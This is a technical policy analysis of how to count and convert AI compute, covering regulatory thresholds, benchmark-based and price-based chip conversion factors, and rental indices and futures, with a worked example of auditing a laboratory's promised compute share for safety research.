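The time a company holds chips seems the better basis for a promised share, because it does not reward waste and the company controls it directly. The company would also need to report utilization so that outsiders can see whether the chips were usable. Operations are the better basis for a cap, because a cap is meant to limit how much research gets done.

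### Rules for what to include

Whichever method it uses, a laboratory must decide which operations to count. The most detailed rules on this exist because some laws single out large AI models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers near the threshold therefore have a strong reason to keep their counts low. The example run, at 9.6 × 10^24 operations, is just under the threshold but would be well over it if recomputation counted.

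*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles meant to prevent developers from gaming such counts. The first is to count everything a developer spends in producing the final system, including on work that was not strictly necessary or not close to the final training run. The next two allow exemptions for free resources that were already openly available and for work done only to reduce risks to society. The other four allow reasonable estimates, require itemized reports that an auditor can check, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and require regular updates to the rules.

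The Frontier Model Forum counts only operations that contribute to the finished model's capabilities, because it regards compute as a proxy for those capabilities. The European Commission follows the same general idea but counts more of the preparation.

| Activity | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | count | exclude | may exclude |
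| Discarded versions and failed experiments | count | exclude | may exclude if staff only learned lessons from them |
| Generating synthetic training data | count | not addressed | count, unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | count | not addressed | may exclude |
| Fine-tuning | count, unless it only reduces risk | not addressed separately | count |
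| Safety testing | exclude if it only reduces risk | not addressed | may exclude |
| Permitted imprecision | reasonable estimates, with reasons | approximations that change the total by less than 5% | 30% of the reported figure |

The clearest disagreement is over whether to count failed experiments. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Casper and colleagues object that this would allow developers to leave substantial parts of the development process out of the count. Excluding failed experiments is reasonable when the count is used to estimate how dangerous a model is, since they do not make it more dangerous. For checking compliance, it is reasonable to include them, because developers who were allowed to decide which work had failed could easily reduce their totals.

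Synthetic data is training material generated by an AI model. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate it, even for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the operations for all 100 count, because the developer could not have selected the best 10 without generating the rest. Erben and colleagues recommended excluding synthetic data that other models could reuse, although they acknowledged that the introduction to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

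In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". Casper and colleagues want the teacher's training to count, since otherwise a student can appear to have required far less compute than it did. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which its developer produced partly by distilling another of its models, DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes R1's training. Casper and colleagues credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teachers, but the final version exempts the teacher's training. The operations a teacher performs to generate private data for the student still count.

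The sources also disagree about whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold does not discourage them. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an auditable report. The European Commission lets developers leave out evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, but counts anything that directly changes the model's parameters, including refusal training. Erben and colleagues warn against exempting safety training because it can also improve capabilities, and the two effects are often hard to separate.

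### Applying the rules to a whole laboratory

These rules all help to decide whether a single model needs closer attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute thresholds should be used this way, to pick out potentially risky models for further scrutiny. But a promise about a laboratory's compute usually concerns a ratio, and an exclusion that makes sense for a single model can distort a ratio badly.

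Excluding discarded work would cause the most trouble, because much safety research consists of experiments on models that nobody intends to release. Suppose that 10% of the safety researchers' operations and 60% of everyone else's went into released models. If only those operations counted, the safety share of the example fleet would fall from 8.2% to 1.5%, even though every chip had done the same work. A laboratory-wide count must include failed runs and experiments, as Casper and colleagues propose. Their principle is also easier to apply to a whole laboratory than to a single model, because an auditor does not have to decide which model benefited from basic research.

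Using a laboratory's annual total mostly avoids the dispute over teacher models. If the laboratory trains a teacher and a student in the same year, the total already includes both, so adding the teacher's training to the student's would count the same operations twice. If another company trained the teacher, those operations do not belong in the laboratory's total because it did not use its own compute for them.

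The safety exemption cannot apply unchanged to a promised share, because the auditor needs to count safety work. Requiring a written justification is still useful, because a company can describe ordinary development as safety work either to lower its count near a threshold or to raise the numerator of a promised share. An itemized report would let an auditor examine those descriptions one by one.

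Recomputation can be counted or excluded, as long as the same rule applies to everyone, but the choice can still affect the result. Suppose the safety researchers must repeat every forward pass because their older chips have too little memory, while the other teams do not. If all the chips run at 40% HFU, the safety share is 8.2% if recomputation is counted and 6.3% if it is not. Counting it would give the laboratory extra credit for assigning its safety researchers less suitable hardware.

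The permitted margins of error are also too wide for a ratio. An error of 30% seldom matters for legal thresholds, which typically distinguish between models whose training compute differs by a factor of ten. But if the laboratory reports that safety research accounted for 20% of its operations and everything else for 80%, with each figure accurate to within 30%, the true safety share could be anywhere from 12% to 32%. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of a model's training compute. If the same allowance applied to a whole laboratory, an entire safety programme could go without detailed tracking.

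Rules written for training barely cover serving customers, which may take up half or more of a company's compute. A model answering a question makes only forward passes, so the formula's multiplier should be about two operations per parameter per token instead of six. If the laboratory used the training formula for everything, it would overstate its commercial workload by a factor of three and understate its safety share.

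The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission count every operation equally, whatever its number format. This is a sensible simplification for training, since Erben and colleagues report only marginal differences between models trained with the same number of 32-bit and 16-bit operations. It works less well for a laboratory that does research in 16-bit arithmetic and serves customers in 4-bit. If the GB200s in the example ran in 4-bit while the A100s and H100s ran in 16-bit, all at the same utilization, the safety share of operations would be only 2.8%. Weighting each operation by its number of bits, as the US export formula does, would bring it back to 8.2%. A laboratory-wide agreement that counts operations should either weight them this way or report each format separately.

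## Converting chips by measured performance

A laboratory can also calculate conversion factors by giving every type of chip the same task and comparing how much each gets done. Tests reveal differences that don't appear in rated speeds. Nvidia's H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, but in one published comparison it generated 2.4 to 3.7 times as much text. In another, a GB200 generated 20 to 100 times as much text as an H100, although its rated speed is only 2.53 times as high.

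### Arithmetic, memory and the links between chips

A chip keeps a model's parameters in its memory and must move them to its arithmetic circuits whenever it uses them. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can move per second. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the H100 can move 3.35 terabytes per second and the H200 can move 4.8. A GB200 can move about 8. Arithmetic has improved faster than memory for much of the industry's history. In data up to 2023, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years, so chips have become more likely to wait for data.

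Large models do not fit on one chip, so several chips each hold part of the model and exchange intermediate results. Slow links between the chips also limit performance, because all the chips have to wait for data.

Engineers use a roofline calculation to estimate whether arithmetic or memory limits a task. In its simplest form, for a single chip, it has three steps:

1. Divide the operations the task needs by the chip's peak operations per second.
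2. Divide the bytes the chip must move by its memory bandwidth.
3. Take the longer of the two times, because a chip can do arithmetic and move data simultaneously.

Suppose an H100 runs a model with 30 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, for a single user. The model processes all the tokens in the user's prompt together, then generates an answer one token at a time. The chip must move all 30 gigabytes of parameters to process the prompt, and again for every token of the answer.

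| | Reading a 2,000-token prompt | Generating one token |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.2 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^10 |
| Time for arithmetic | 61 milliseconds | 0.03 milliseconds |
| Time to move 30 gigabytes | 9 milliseconds | 9 milliseconds |
| What limits the task | arithmetic | memory |

For reading prompts, the right conversion factor is the ratio of rated speeds. The same prompt takes 192 milliseconds on an A100 and 24 on a GB200, and the safety researchers' share of the example fleet is 8.2%, as before. For generating text, the right factor is the ratio of memory bandwidths. The fastest version of the A100 moves about 2.04 terabytes per second, so the safety share is

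2.04 ÷ (2.04 + 3.35 + 8) = 15.2%.

The laboratory has still broken its promise of 20%, but by a much smaller margin. If its A100s were the version with the slowest memory, the share would be 12%.

Operators rarely serve one person at a time. If the H100 generates text for 100 users at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them. Moving the data still takes 9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic now takes 3. At about 300 users, arithmetic starts to limit the chip's output, and the right conversion factor shifts from relative bandwidth towards relative arithmetic speed. The factor for a chip therefore depends on how many people use it at once, even for the same model.

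A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read in a conversation, and this example leaves out the memory they take up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) includes that memory in a roofline calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200s. If 100 users each submit 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, reading the prompts takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of data movement. Generating the answers takes about 920 milliseconds of data movement and no more than about 50 of arithmetic. An efficient operator has the rack read new prompts while it generates answers to earlier ones. Arithmetic then becomes the limit at about 870 users, or at only 130 if the prompts are 25,000 tokens long.

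Epoch AI checked its method against 111 test runs of a closely related model, Kimi K2.5, on Nvidia chips. The best fit assumed that the chips reached 65% of their rated speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, plus a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it includes the time chips spend exchanging data, which the calculation does not model separately. A conversion factor based on rated bandwidth is accurate only if every type of chip reaches the same percentage of its rating, and chips with different links probably do not.

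### InferenceX

InferenceX is SemiAnalysis' public benchmark for inference, which means running a finished model. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes continuous tests on hundreds of chips with popular open-source software. SemiAnalysis prefers continuous testing because one-off results soon become obsolete. According to its *About InferenceX*, participants in one-off tests also often submit software built specially for the test, so their results do not reflect normal use.

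The main measure is tokens per second per chip. It depends on response speed, which is the number of tokens per second that each user receives. Tom's Hardware explains that a chip produces the most tokens in total when it serves many users at once, but each user then gets a slower response. Comparisons between chips therefore have to hold response speed constant.

SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs H200* and *GB200 NVL72 vs H100* each compare output at three response speeds. The NVL72 is a rack of 72 linked GPUs. The table below gives tokens per second per chip and the resulting ratio.

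| Response speed | H200 ÷ H100 | GB200 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 1,779 ÷ 740 = 2.4 | 5,383 ÷ 269 = 20 |
| Middle | 890 ÷ 281 = 3.2 | 4,419 ÷ 77.4 = 57 |
| Fastest | 566 ÷ 154 = 3.7 | 2,387 ÷ 23.3 = 102 |

SemiAnalysis interpolates these figures from its test results. Visitors to the site can change the model, number format, text length and response speed, and each of these can change the ratio. The two columns evidently come from different settings, since the H100 produces roughly three to seven times as much in the first as in the second, so dividing one column by the other would not give a valid comparison of a GB200 with an H200. If a contract gave a GB200 a factor of 57 without recording all four settings, an auditor could not reproduce that figure.

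The H200's memory is only 1.43 times as fast as the H100's, so bandwidth alone cannot explain a lead of 2.4 or more. Memory size probably explains much of the rest. In a 4-bit format, Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves 140 for users' conversations. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 628, or 4.5 times as much. Epoch AI calculates that an 8,000-token conversation needs about 0.28 gigabytes, so there is room for about 60 such conversations per H100, 280 per H200 and, in a full rack, 640 per GB200. In H100-equivalents, the three chips count as 1, 1 and 2.53.

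The GB200's lead over the H100 grows with response speed. From the slowest setting to the fastest, the H100's output falls by 91% and the GB200's by 56%. The links between chips help explain this. An operator can speed up responses by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip reads fewer parameters per token. Fast links connect all 72 chips in a GB200 rack, but usually only the eight H100s within a server.

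These ratios also depend on the software each chip runs. The second version of InferenceX covers disaggregated serving, in which some chips read prompts while others generate answers, and wide expert parallelism, which spreads a model's specialised parts across many chips. In another technique, speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold. If an operator used it on the GB200s but not on the H100s, the measured ratio could nearly double with no change in hardware. Engineers also keep improving the software for chips already in service, so a measured factor should be reported with the date it was measured.

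SemiAnalysis did not include the A100 in its first release, so these results do not provide a factor for every chip in the example fleet. They do provide an upper limit for the safety share. An A100 is slower than an H100 in both arithmetic and memory, so its factor should be no more than 1. At the slowest response speed, the safety share is then at most

1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 20) = 4.5%,

and at the fastest it is below 1%. These figures assume that the laboratory rents its GB200s in full racks. A factor of 20 describes the performance of a linked system, and a laboratory should not apply it to a few GB200s that it has given to a research team separately.

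### The Inference Performance Index

InferenceX measures only the chips that SemiAnalysis can test with working software. On 9 November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (IPI) to compare a wider range of chips. The index uses hardware specifications to estimate how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work through long tasks.

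The technology site iXBT's Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the workload as requests that each have 262,000 tokens of earlier text already stored in memory, with the model processing about 1,000 new tokens. The inputs are the chip's arithmetic speed, the size and bandwidth of its memory, the speed of its links to other chips, and its support for number formats with fewer bits.

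This workload needs a lot of memory. If a model needs as much memory per token as Kimi K2.6, the stored text for one request takes about 9 gigabytes. An H200 could hold at most 15 such requests and a GB300 at most 31, and that would leave no room for the model itself. The GB300 is a successor to the GB200 with more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic.

By the index, one GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200. In H100-equivalents, it would count for about 2.5 times as much as an H200, assuming it has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, made up 50% of the world's AI computing capacity by rated speed but 73% by the index. The B300 and GB300 accounted for 47 percentage points of that 73%, and the B200 and GB200 for the other 26. Google's TPUv7 accounted for another 14% of capacity by the index.

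Per H100-equivalent, Blackwell chips therefore supply about 2.7 times as much capacity for this workload as the other chips. A company with the same mix could give its safety researchers every chip except the Blackwells and report a share of 50% by rated speed, although their share would be 27% by the index.

Epoch AI also used the index to estimate that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for rated speed. The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold estimate is 4.2 to 5.1, which accounts for uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies shipped.

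Epoch AI notes that the index does not account for how mature a chip's software is or how efficiently a given model runs on it. When Epoch AI checked the index against the model Kimi K3, a GB300's actual output was about half the estimate. A shortfall that was the same for every chip would cancel out in the ratio. But if an H200 reached 80% of its estimate and a GB300 only 50%, the factor between them would drop from 8 to 5. The index is also specific to agents with very long texts, so it would be a poor basis for converting chips that train models or answer short questions.

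### Measuring training

Rated speed is a better guide to training than to inference. A model in training processes many tokens together, as it does when reading a prompt, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each parameter it fetches. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, a guide from a company that sells its own AI chips, also describes training as limited by arithmetic more often than inference is.

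A performance test can still correct the ratings. Suppose one chip is rated at 2,500 trillion operations per second and another at 2,000 trillion, but both reach 1,800 trillion when multiplying large matrices. Converting by the ratings would give the first chip 25% more credit for the same work.

The best-known benchmark for whole training runs is MLPerf Training, from the industry consortium MLCommons. It records how long a system takes to train a specified model to a specified quality. The quality requirement matters because a chip can process more tokens per second by using fewer bits per number, but the model may then learn less from each token. An auditor can calculate a conversion factor by comparing two systems with equal numbers of chips. If 512 H100s took 60 minutes and 512 of another chip took 25, the other chip's factor would be 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4.

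The systems should be the same size because adding chips brings diminishing returns. The chips have to exchange more data, and a larger system is more likely to have a faulty part that interrupts the run. Google Cloud recommends measuring tokens per second per chip on the smallest workable system, then again with 256, 1,024 and 4,096 chips. It also recommends that measurements of useful output leave out time lost to faults and recovery. Companies choose which systems they enter in MLPerf, so a chip with excellent results in a small, carefully tuned cluster may do worse in a laboratory's large one.

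MLPerf also has an inference benchmark. Version 6.1, released on 16 September 2026, added tests of AI agents and of systems that look up documents before answering (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS*). The new tests bring the benchmark closer to current commercial use, but an agreement that named only "MLPerf" would leave unclear which tests and which version counted.

### Building a factor from a basket of tasks

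No single test represents everything a laboratory does, so an agreement can combine several. Particle physicists rate computers this way with a benchmark called HEPscore. For AI chips, the parties would choose a set of tasks and a reference machine, such as an H100 in an eight-chip server. They would divide each chip's result on each task by the reference machine's, give each task a weight, and average the ratios.

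The kind of average matters when the ratios differ widely, because the result of an ordinary average depends on which chip is the reference machine. Suppose the basket gives equal weight to training, where a GB200 is worth 2.53 H100s, and to generating text with a large model, where it is worth 20. With the H100 as the reference, the ordinary average makes a GB200 worth 11.3 H100s. If the GB200 were the reference instead, the H100 would score 1 ÷ 2.53 = 0.40 on training and 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 on generation. Its average would be 0.22, making a GB200 worth only 4.5 H100s.

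The geometric mean avoids this problem. For two equally weighted ratios, it is the square root of their product:

√(2.53 × 20) = 7.1.

If the GB200 were the reference machine, the H100 would score √(0.40 × 0.05) = 0.14, so a GB200 would again be worth 7.1 H100s. If the weights are unequal, the parties raise each ratio to the power of its weight and multiply the results.

When the ratios are close together, the choice of average hardly matters. In an example from Google Cloud, one chip runs four training tasks at 0.82, 0.72, 0.77 and 0.85 times the speed of another. The ordinary average and the geometric mean are both 0.79.

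The geometric mean also has a drawback, because it does not correspond to the time any actual work takes. Suppose an H100 spends half of each day on training and half on generation. A GB200 would finish the same work in 0.5 ÷ 2.53 + 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.22 days, so for this mix it is worth 4.5 H100s, not 7.1. Total time is more accurate if a laboratory knows its mix of work and expects it to stay the same, but the geometric mean is preferable when the weights are a compromise between parties with different needs, because nobody can gain by arguing over which machine to use as the reference.

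The parties can still gain by arguing about which tasks to include and how to weight them. The example laboratory wants its safety researchers' A100s to count for as much as possible, so it would favour tests on which old chips do almost as well as new ones. Many small experiments are like this, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for a disk or for the server's main processor. If every chip scored 1 on such tests, and they made up 60% of the basket and training the other 40%, the safety share would rise to 20.5%. The laboratory could defend these weights by pointing out that safety researchers run many small experiments.

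The table below applies several tests and baskets to the fleet. It uses InferenceX's slowest setting for generation with a large model. The A100's factor in the equal basket is the geometric mean of its relative speed and relative bandwidth.

| Test or basket | A100 | H100 | GB200 | Safety share | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, estimated from rated speed | 0.315 | 1 | 2.53 | 8.2% | no |
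| Generation with a small model for one user | 0.61 | 1 | 2.39 | 15.2% | no |
| Generation with a large model | at most 1 | 1 | 20 | at most 4.5% | no |
| Training and large-model generation, equal weights | 0.44 | 1 | 7.1 | 5.1% | no |
| 40% training, 60% small experiments | 0.63 | 1 | 1.45 | 20.5% | yes |
| Memory size, with 80-gigabyte A100s | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 23% | yes |

A company that contributes new chips to a common pool has the opposite interest. If it contributed GB200 racks, for example, it would want the basket to consist of large models, long texts and fast responses.

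Results published by chip designers show how much a chip's measured advantage can depend on the choice of measure. OpenAI used InferenceX to test Jalapeño, an inference chip it developed with Broadcom, on three models. Business Today's *OpenAI reveals how Jalapeño Chip performs, wider deployment coming in 2027* reports that, on one measure, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems. On another measure, the advantage ranged from 8.6 to 104.3 times, depending on the model.

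One of the three models was OpenAI's own GPT-OSS 120B. Google Cloud warns against judging Google's chips by this model. One part of the model is 64 wide, but the chips' circuits work best with multiples of 256, so the chips waste time multiplying the zeros that fill the gap. Google Cloud suggests testing with models that suit the hardware, such as Google's own Gemma 4. Both companies have a technical case, because a test on an unsuitable model underrates a chip for anyone who can choose another model but is accurate for a laboratory that has to run that one.

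Chip makers can also improve their factors through software. When SemiAnalysis launched its benchmark, AMD provided chips, and dozens of its staff helped find faults and optimize performance. This help makes the results better reflect what AMD's chips can do, but a maker that offers less help may get a lower factor for equally good hardware.

The simplest protection is to fix the tasks, weights and settings before anyone decides which chips to assign or contribute. The settings must include a response speed. Google Cloud recommends setting a strict limit on delay, adding simultaneous requests until the system exceeds that limit, and recording the output per chip at that point. The parties could also draw the tasks from a log of the laboratory's past work, which would make it harder to choose tasks that favour one kind of chip.

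### One general factor or separate factors

A general factor for each type of chip is easy to use, because an auditor needs only an inventory of chips. But no single factor describes a GB200 well. Its rated factor of 2.53 is a reasonable estimate for training, but it is 8 to 40 times too low for the large-model generation in SemiAnalysis' comparison. The equal basket's factor of 7.1 is too high for training and too low for serving a large model to many customers.

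Separate factors for training and inference are more accurate, but adding the two kinds of compute can make the safety share misleading. Suppose the laboratory trains models on its A100s and H100s and serves customers with its GB200s. If an H100-hour counts as 1 for either purpose, the safety share is 0.315 ÷ (0.315 + 1 + 20) = 1.5%. If the laboratory then switched the GB200s to training, the share would rise to 8.2%, even though the safety researchers had gained no compute. An agreement with separate factors should therefore set separate targets, such as 20% of training compute and 20% of inference compute.

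Separate targets require records of what each chip was doing, and the boundary between training and generation is not always clear. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Developers call this training, but the chips can spend much of their time generating text. A laboratory could classify these hours in whichever way favoured it. The agreement could prevent this by splitting such a job into its generation and training stages and converting the hours in each with a separate factor.

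For a promise about a laboratory's total compute, a general factor based on rated speed still seems better. It is less accurate than a good benchmark, but outsiders can check it, and neither side can gain by choosing the tests. For a promise with a narrower purpose, the parties should measure performance on that purpose. If safety researchers mainly need to study a trillion-parameter model, for example, the laboratory should report how many tokens per second the researchers' chips can generate with that model. Kimi K2.6 would need at least seven 80-gigabyte A100s just to load.

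## Converting compute through prices

To convert by price, an auditor divides a chip's hourly rent by that of an H100. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and another chip for $5, the other chip's conversion factor is 2.5. This spares the parties to an agreement a potentially long argument about how to weight a basket of benchmarks, because the rent already reflects what customers think a chip's speed, memory and links to other chips are worth together.

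### What a rent measures

The argument for prices relies on competition among renters. If a GB200 did three times as much useful work as an H100 but cost only twice as much to rent, customers would switch to it until the gap in rents widened. At August 2025 rents, an H200 would have counted for 23% more than an H100, although their rated speeds are equal, and calculating that figure doesn't require choosing a benchmark.

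Renters use chips for different workloads, however. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that large models made up of many specialised parts run best on racks of GB300s, while H100s can offer the best value for training. The market rent reflects demand for both uses. It therefore measures what a laboratory gives up by assigning a chip to its safety researchers, since it could have rented the chip out or rented one fewer itself, but not how much those researchers can do with the chip.

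Rents also depend on things other than the chip. When chips are scarce, the same hardware costs more. Rents also vary with the length of the contract. In early 2026, some customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200 at short notice, while others renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. Carmen Li, chief executive of the price-data company Silicon Data, said in an announcement from CME Group (2026) that prices can “vary dramatically across providers, regions and contract structures”. Large customers negotiate discounts, and some contracts include storage, networking or technical support.

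Converting compute by price is fair only if all the rental prices come from the same kind of contract, signed at about the same time. Otherwise, one chip can get extra credit just because someone rented it at short notice.

### From Anthropic's spending to H100-equivalents

Prices can also turn a company's spending into an estimate of its computing capacity. Epoch AI did this for Anthropic at the end of 2024, because it had no figure for the electrical power Anthropic's chips used at that time. The calculation has four steps:

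1. Take the company's annual spending on cloud computing. The news site The Information reported $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025.
2. Estimate how fast the company was spending at the end of 2024. Smooth exponential growth would give about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI's central assumption is that growth was faster later in 2025, which lowers the rate to $3.58 billion.
3. Estimate the price of one H100-equivalent for an hour. Epoch AI uses $1.95.
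4. Divide the spending rate by the price of one H100-equivalent for a year of 8,760 hours.

The result is

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e.

The price in the third step requires the most judgment. Rents for H100s on one-year contracts fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. But its bill may have included services other than chip time, which would raise the effective price. Epoch AI uses a range of $1.51 to $2.52 an hour.

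Changing only the price within that range moves the estimate from 271,000 H100e down to 162,000. Changing only the spending rate, from $2.73 billion to $4.47 billion, moves it from 160,000 to 262,000. With both uncertainties included, Epoch AI's 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000.

This interval is too wide to check most promises about compute shares. If a company with Anthropic's estimated capacity gave its safety researchers 40,000 H100e, the central estimate of their share would be 19%, but the interval would run from 13% to 28%. An outsider could identify a share of 2% this way but could not tell 15% from 20%.

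The method is also less reliable for comparing companies that use different chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 42% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI did. Yet OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of that year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. This estimate of a competitor's capacity may be wrong. Epoch AI suggests several other explanations, including that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year and that its many Amazon and Google chips cost less. If cheaper chips are the reason, an auditor who converted both companies' bills at the same price per H100e would underestimate Anthropic's compute.

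### How the index makers measure rents

An agreement that converts compute by price needs a source for the prices, such as a rental price index. This is a regularly published figure for the going price of renting a given type of chip for an hour. Three companies that produce one for the H100 collect their data differently.

Silicon Data publishes daily indices of on-demand rents, which customers pay for chips they can use immediately and give up at any time. It collects prices from cloud companies, data centres that host other firms' machines, and the private rental market, then adjusts them to a standard hourly price, according to 金融界's *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Ornn uses only completed trades in the spot market, where customers rent spare chips at the current price. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about one-year contracts,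 checks the prices they report against actual transactions, and publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

The indices can disagree even if all three companies do their work well. Short rentals usually cost more per hour because the chip may sit idle afterwards. In a shortage, longer rentals can cost more instead. Li said in August 2026 that buyers were paying a premium to secure chips for longer, according to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*.

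On-demand prices also react slowly. SemiAnalysis explains that providers usually set a fixed price and change it only when too many or too few of their chips are in use. Suppose a provider charges $2.50 an hour from January to March while the share of its chips being rented rises from 70% to 100%. An index of posted prices would show no change, even though the provider would have no chips left to rent by March.

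SemiAnalysis regards one-year contracts as a better guide than spot prices because most rentals run for at least six months at privately negotiated prices. It has an interest in this argument because it sells more detailed price data and helps arrange rentals, but the argument is sound for a laboratory that holds chips for years. Survey respondents may misreport rental prices because they benefit from higher or lower figures. Completed trades are harder to misreport, but an index limited to the spot market leaves out most of the chips that AI laboratories use.

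### Rents in 2025 and 2026

SemiAnalysis' one-year index of H100 rents rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, an increase of 38%. It passed $2 in late January and gained another 15 to 20% by the second half of February. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips became available. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for AI agents, generated images and video, and openly available models. Rising memory prices also made new servers more expensive, so some operators delayed their purchases.

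By March, customers could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 to rent for any length of time. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left. AI laboratories added to the shortage by renewing contracts on their older chips instead of returning them to the market.

The rise seems to have slowed by summer. In August, Li said rents for the A100 and H100 had increased by about 20% since January and had been roughly flat for 20 days. That increase is close to the one SemiAnalysis recorded between late January and March, although the two companies measure different kinds of rental.

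The level of rents is less certain than their direction. Epoch AI cites $1.30 for an H100 in August 2025, also from SemiAnalysis survey figures, but SemiAnalysis describes $1.70 two months later as the low point. The two figures presumably cover different contracts. A company that took its starting price from the $1.30 series and its later price from the other would report a rise of 81% instead of 38%.

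### Futures and the reliability of the indices

Exchanges want to use these indices for futures, which let a buyer and a seller fix a price now for a later month. CME Group planned to start trading two such contracts on 5 October 2026, one for the H100 and one for the B200. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, and traders could buy contracts for any of the next 36 months.

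The contracts would settle in cash against Silicon Data's indices, so nobody would deliver any chips. Suppose a safety programme needs 1,000 H100s for a month next year and buys 1,000 contracts at $2.35 an hour. If the index stands at $2.75 when the contracts expire, the programme receives $0.40 × 730 × 1,000 = $292,000. This covers the increase in its rent if the price it pays has risen by the same amount. In a shortage like that of March 2026, however, the programme might still be unable to find chips to rent.

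Trading did not begin in October. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator, extended its review in September, and on 4 November CME agreed to extend it by another 60 days, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026). CME agreed on the condition that no other regulated exchange lists a similar contract in the meantime. The first trades are therefore unlikely before early 2027.

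Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, has announced cash-settled contracts based on Ornn's index. It says these need regulatory approval. It has also announced cash-settled contracts on an index from the company NATIVX, which adjusts the price of compute for energy. Neither product appears to have started trading, since 金融界 reported on 11 November that no standardised long-term compute futures were publicly traded. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained in August that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product, but 金融界 lists Kalshi only among the companies that have announced plans.

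The reasons for the delay also matter to anyone considering an index for a compute commitment. US law requires the settlement price of a futures contract to be reliable, public and timely, and to come from a market with enough trading, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026). The CFTC doubts that the rental market is ready, because companies agree most prices privately without reporting them, and a few large suppliers could influence an index.

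Some responses to the CFTC's request for comments were blunter. Andrawes Bahou, who heads the startup Compute Desk, warned that somebody would probably manipulate an index of on-demand and short-term rents, because there are few trades and moving the price would cost little. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, considers compute futures useful in principle but pointed out that related companies could trade with one another to create an impression of demand.

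Another concern is that an exchange and some of its likely traders own part of an index maker whose figures determine who gets paid. CME and several trading firms, including DRW and Jump, hold shares in Silicon Data. The Next Web notes that this is common for commodity benchmarks.

An AI laboratory could have a similar conflict of interest if it had promised a contribution measured by an index and also rented out chips, because its own trades could affect the conversion factor. An agreement could reduce this risk by averaging the index over several months, excluding trades between related companies, and naming a second index to use if the first diverges far from it.

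### Pledges fixed in dollars

Some promises specify an amount of money rather than compute. If a company pledges $100 million a year for safety researchers' compute, the number of chip-hours that money buys changes with rents. The table below uses one-year H100 rents from Epoch AI for 2023 and from SemiAnalysis for later dates.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | H100-hours for $100 million | H100s for a full year |
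|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $3.00 | 33 million | 3,800 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | 59 million | 6,700 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | 43 million | 4,900 |

The amount of compute the pledge paid for would have grown by 76% between 2023 and October 2025, then shrunk by 28% over the next five months, even though the company would have spent exactly the dollar amount it promised throughout.

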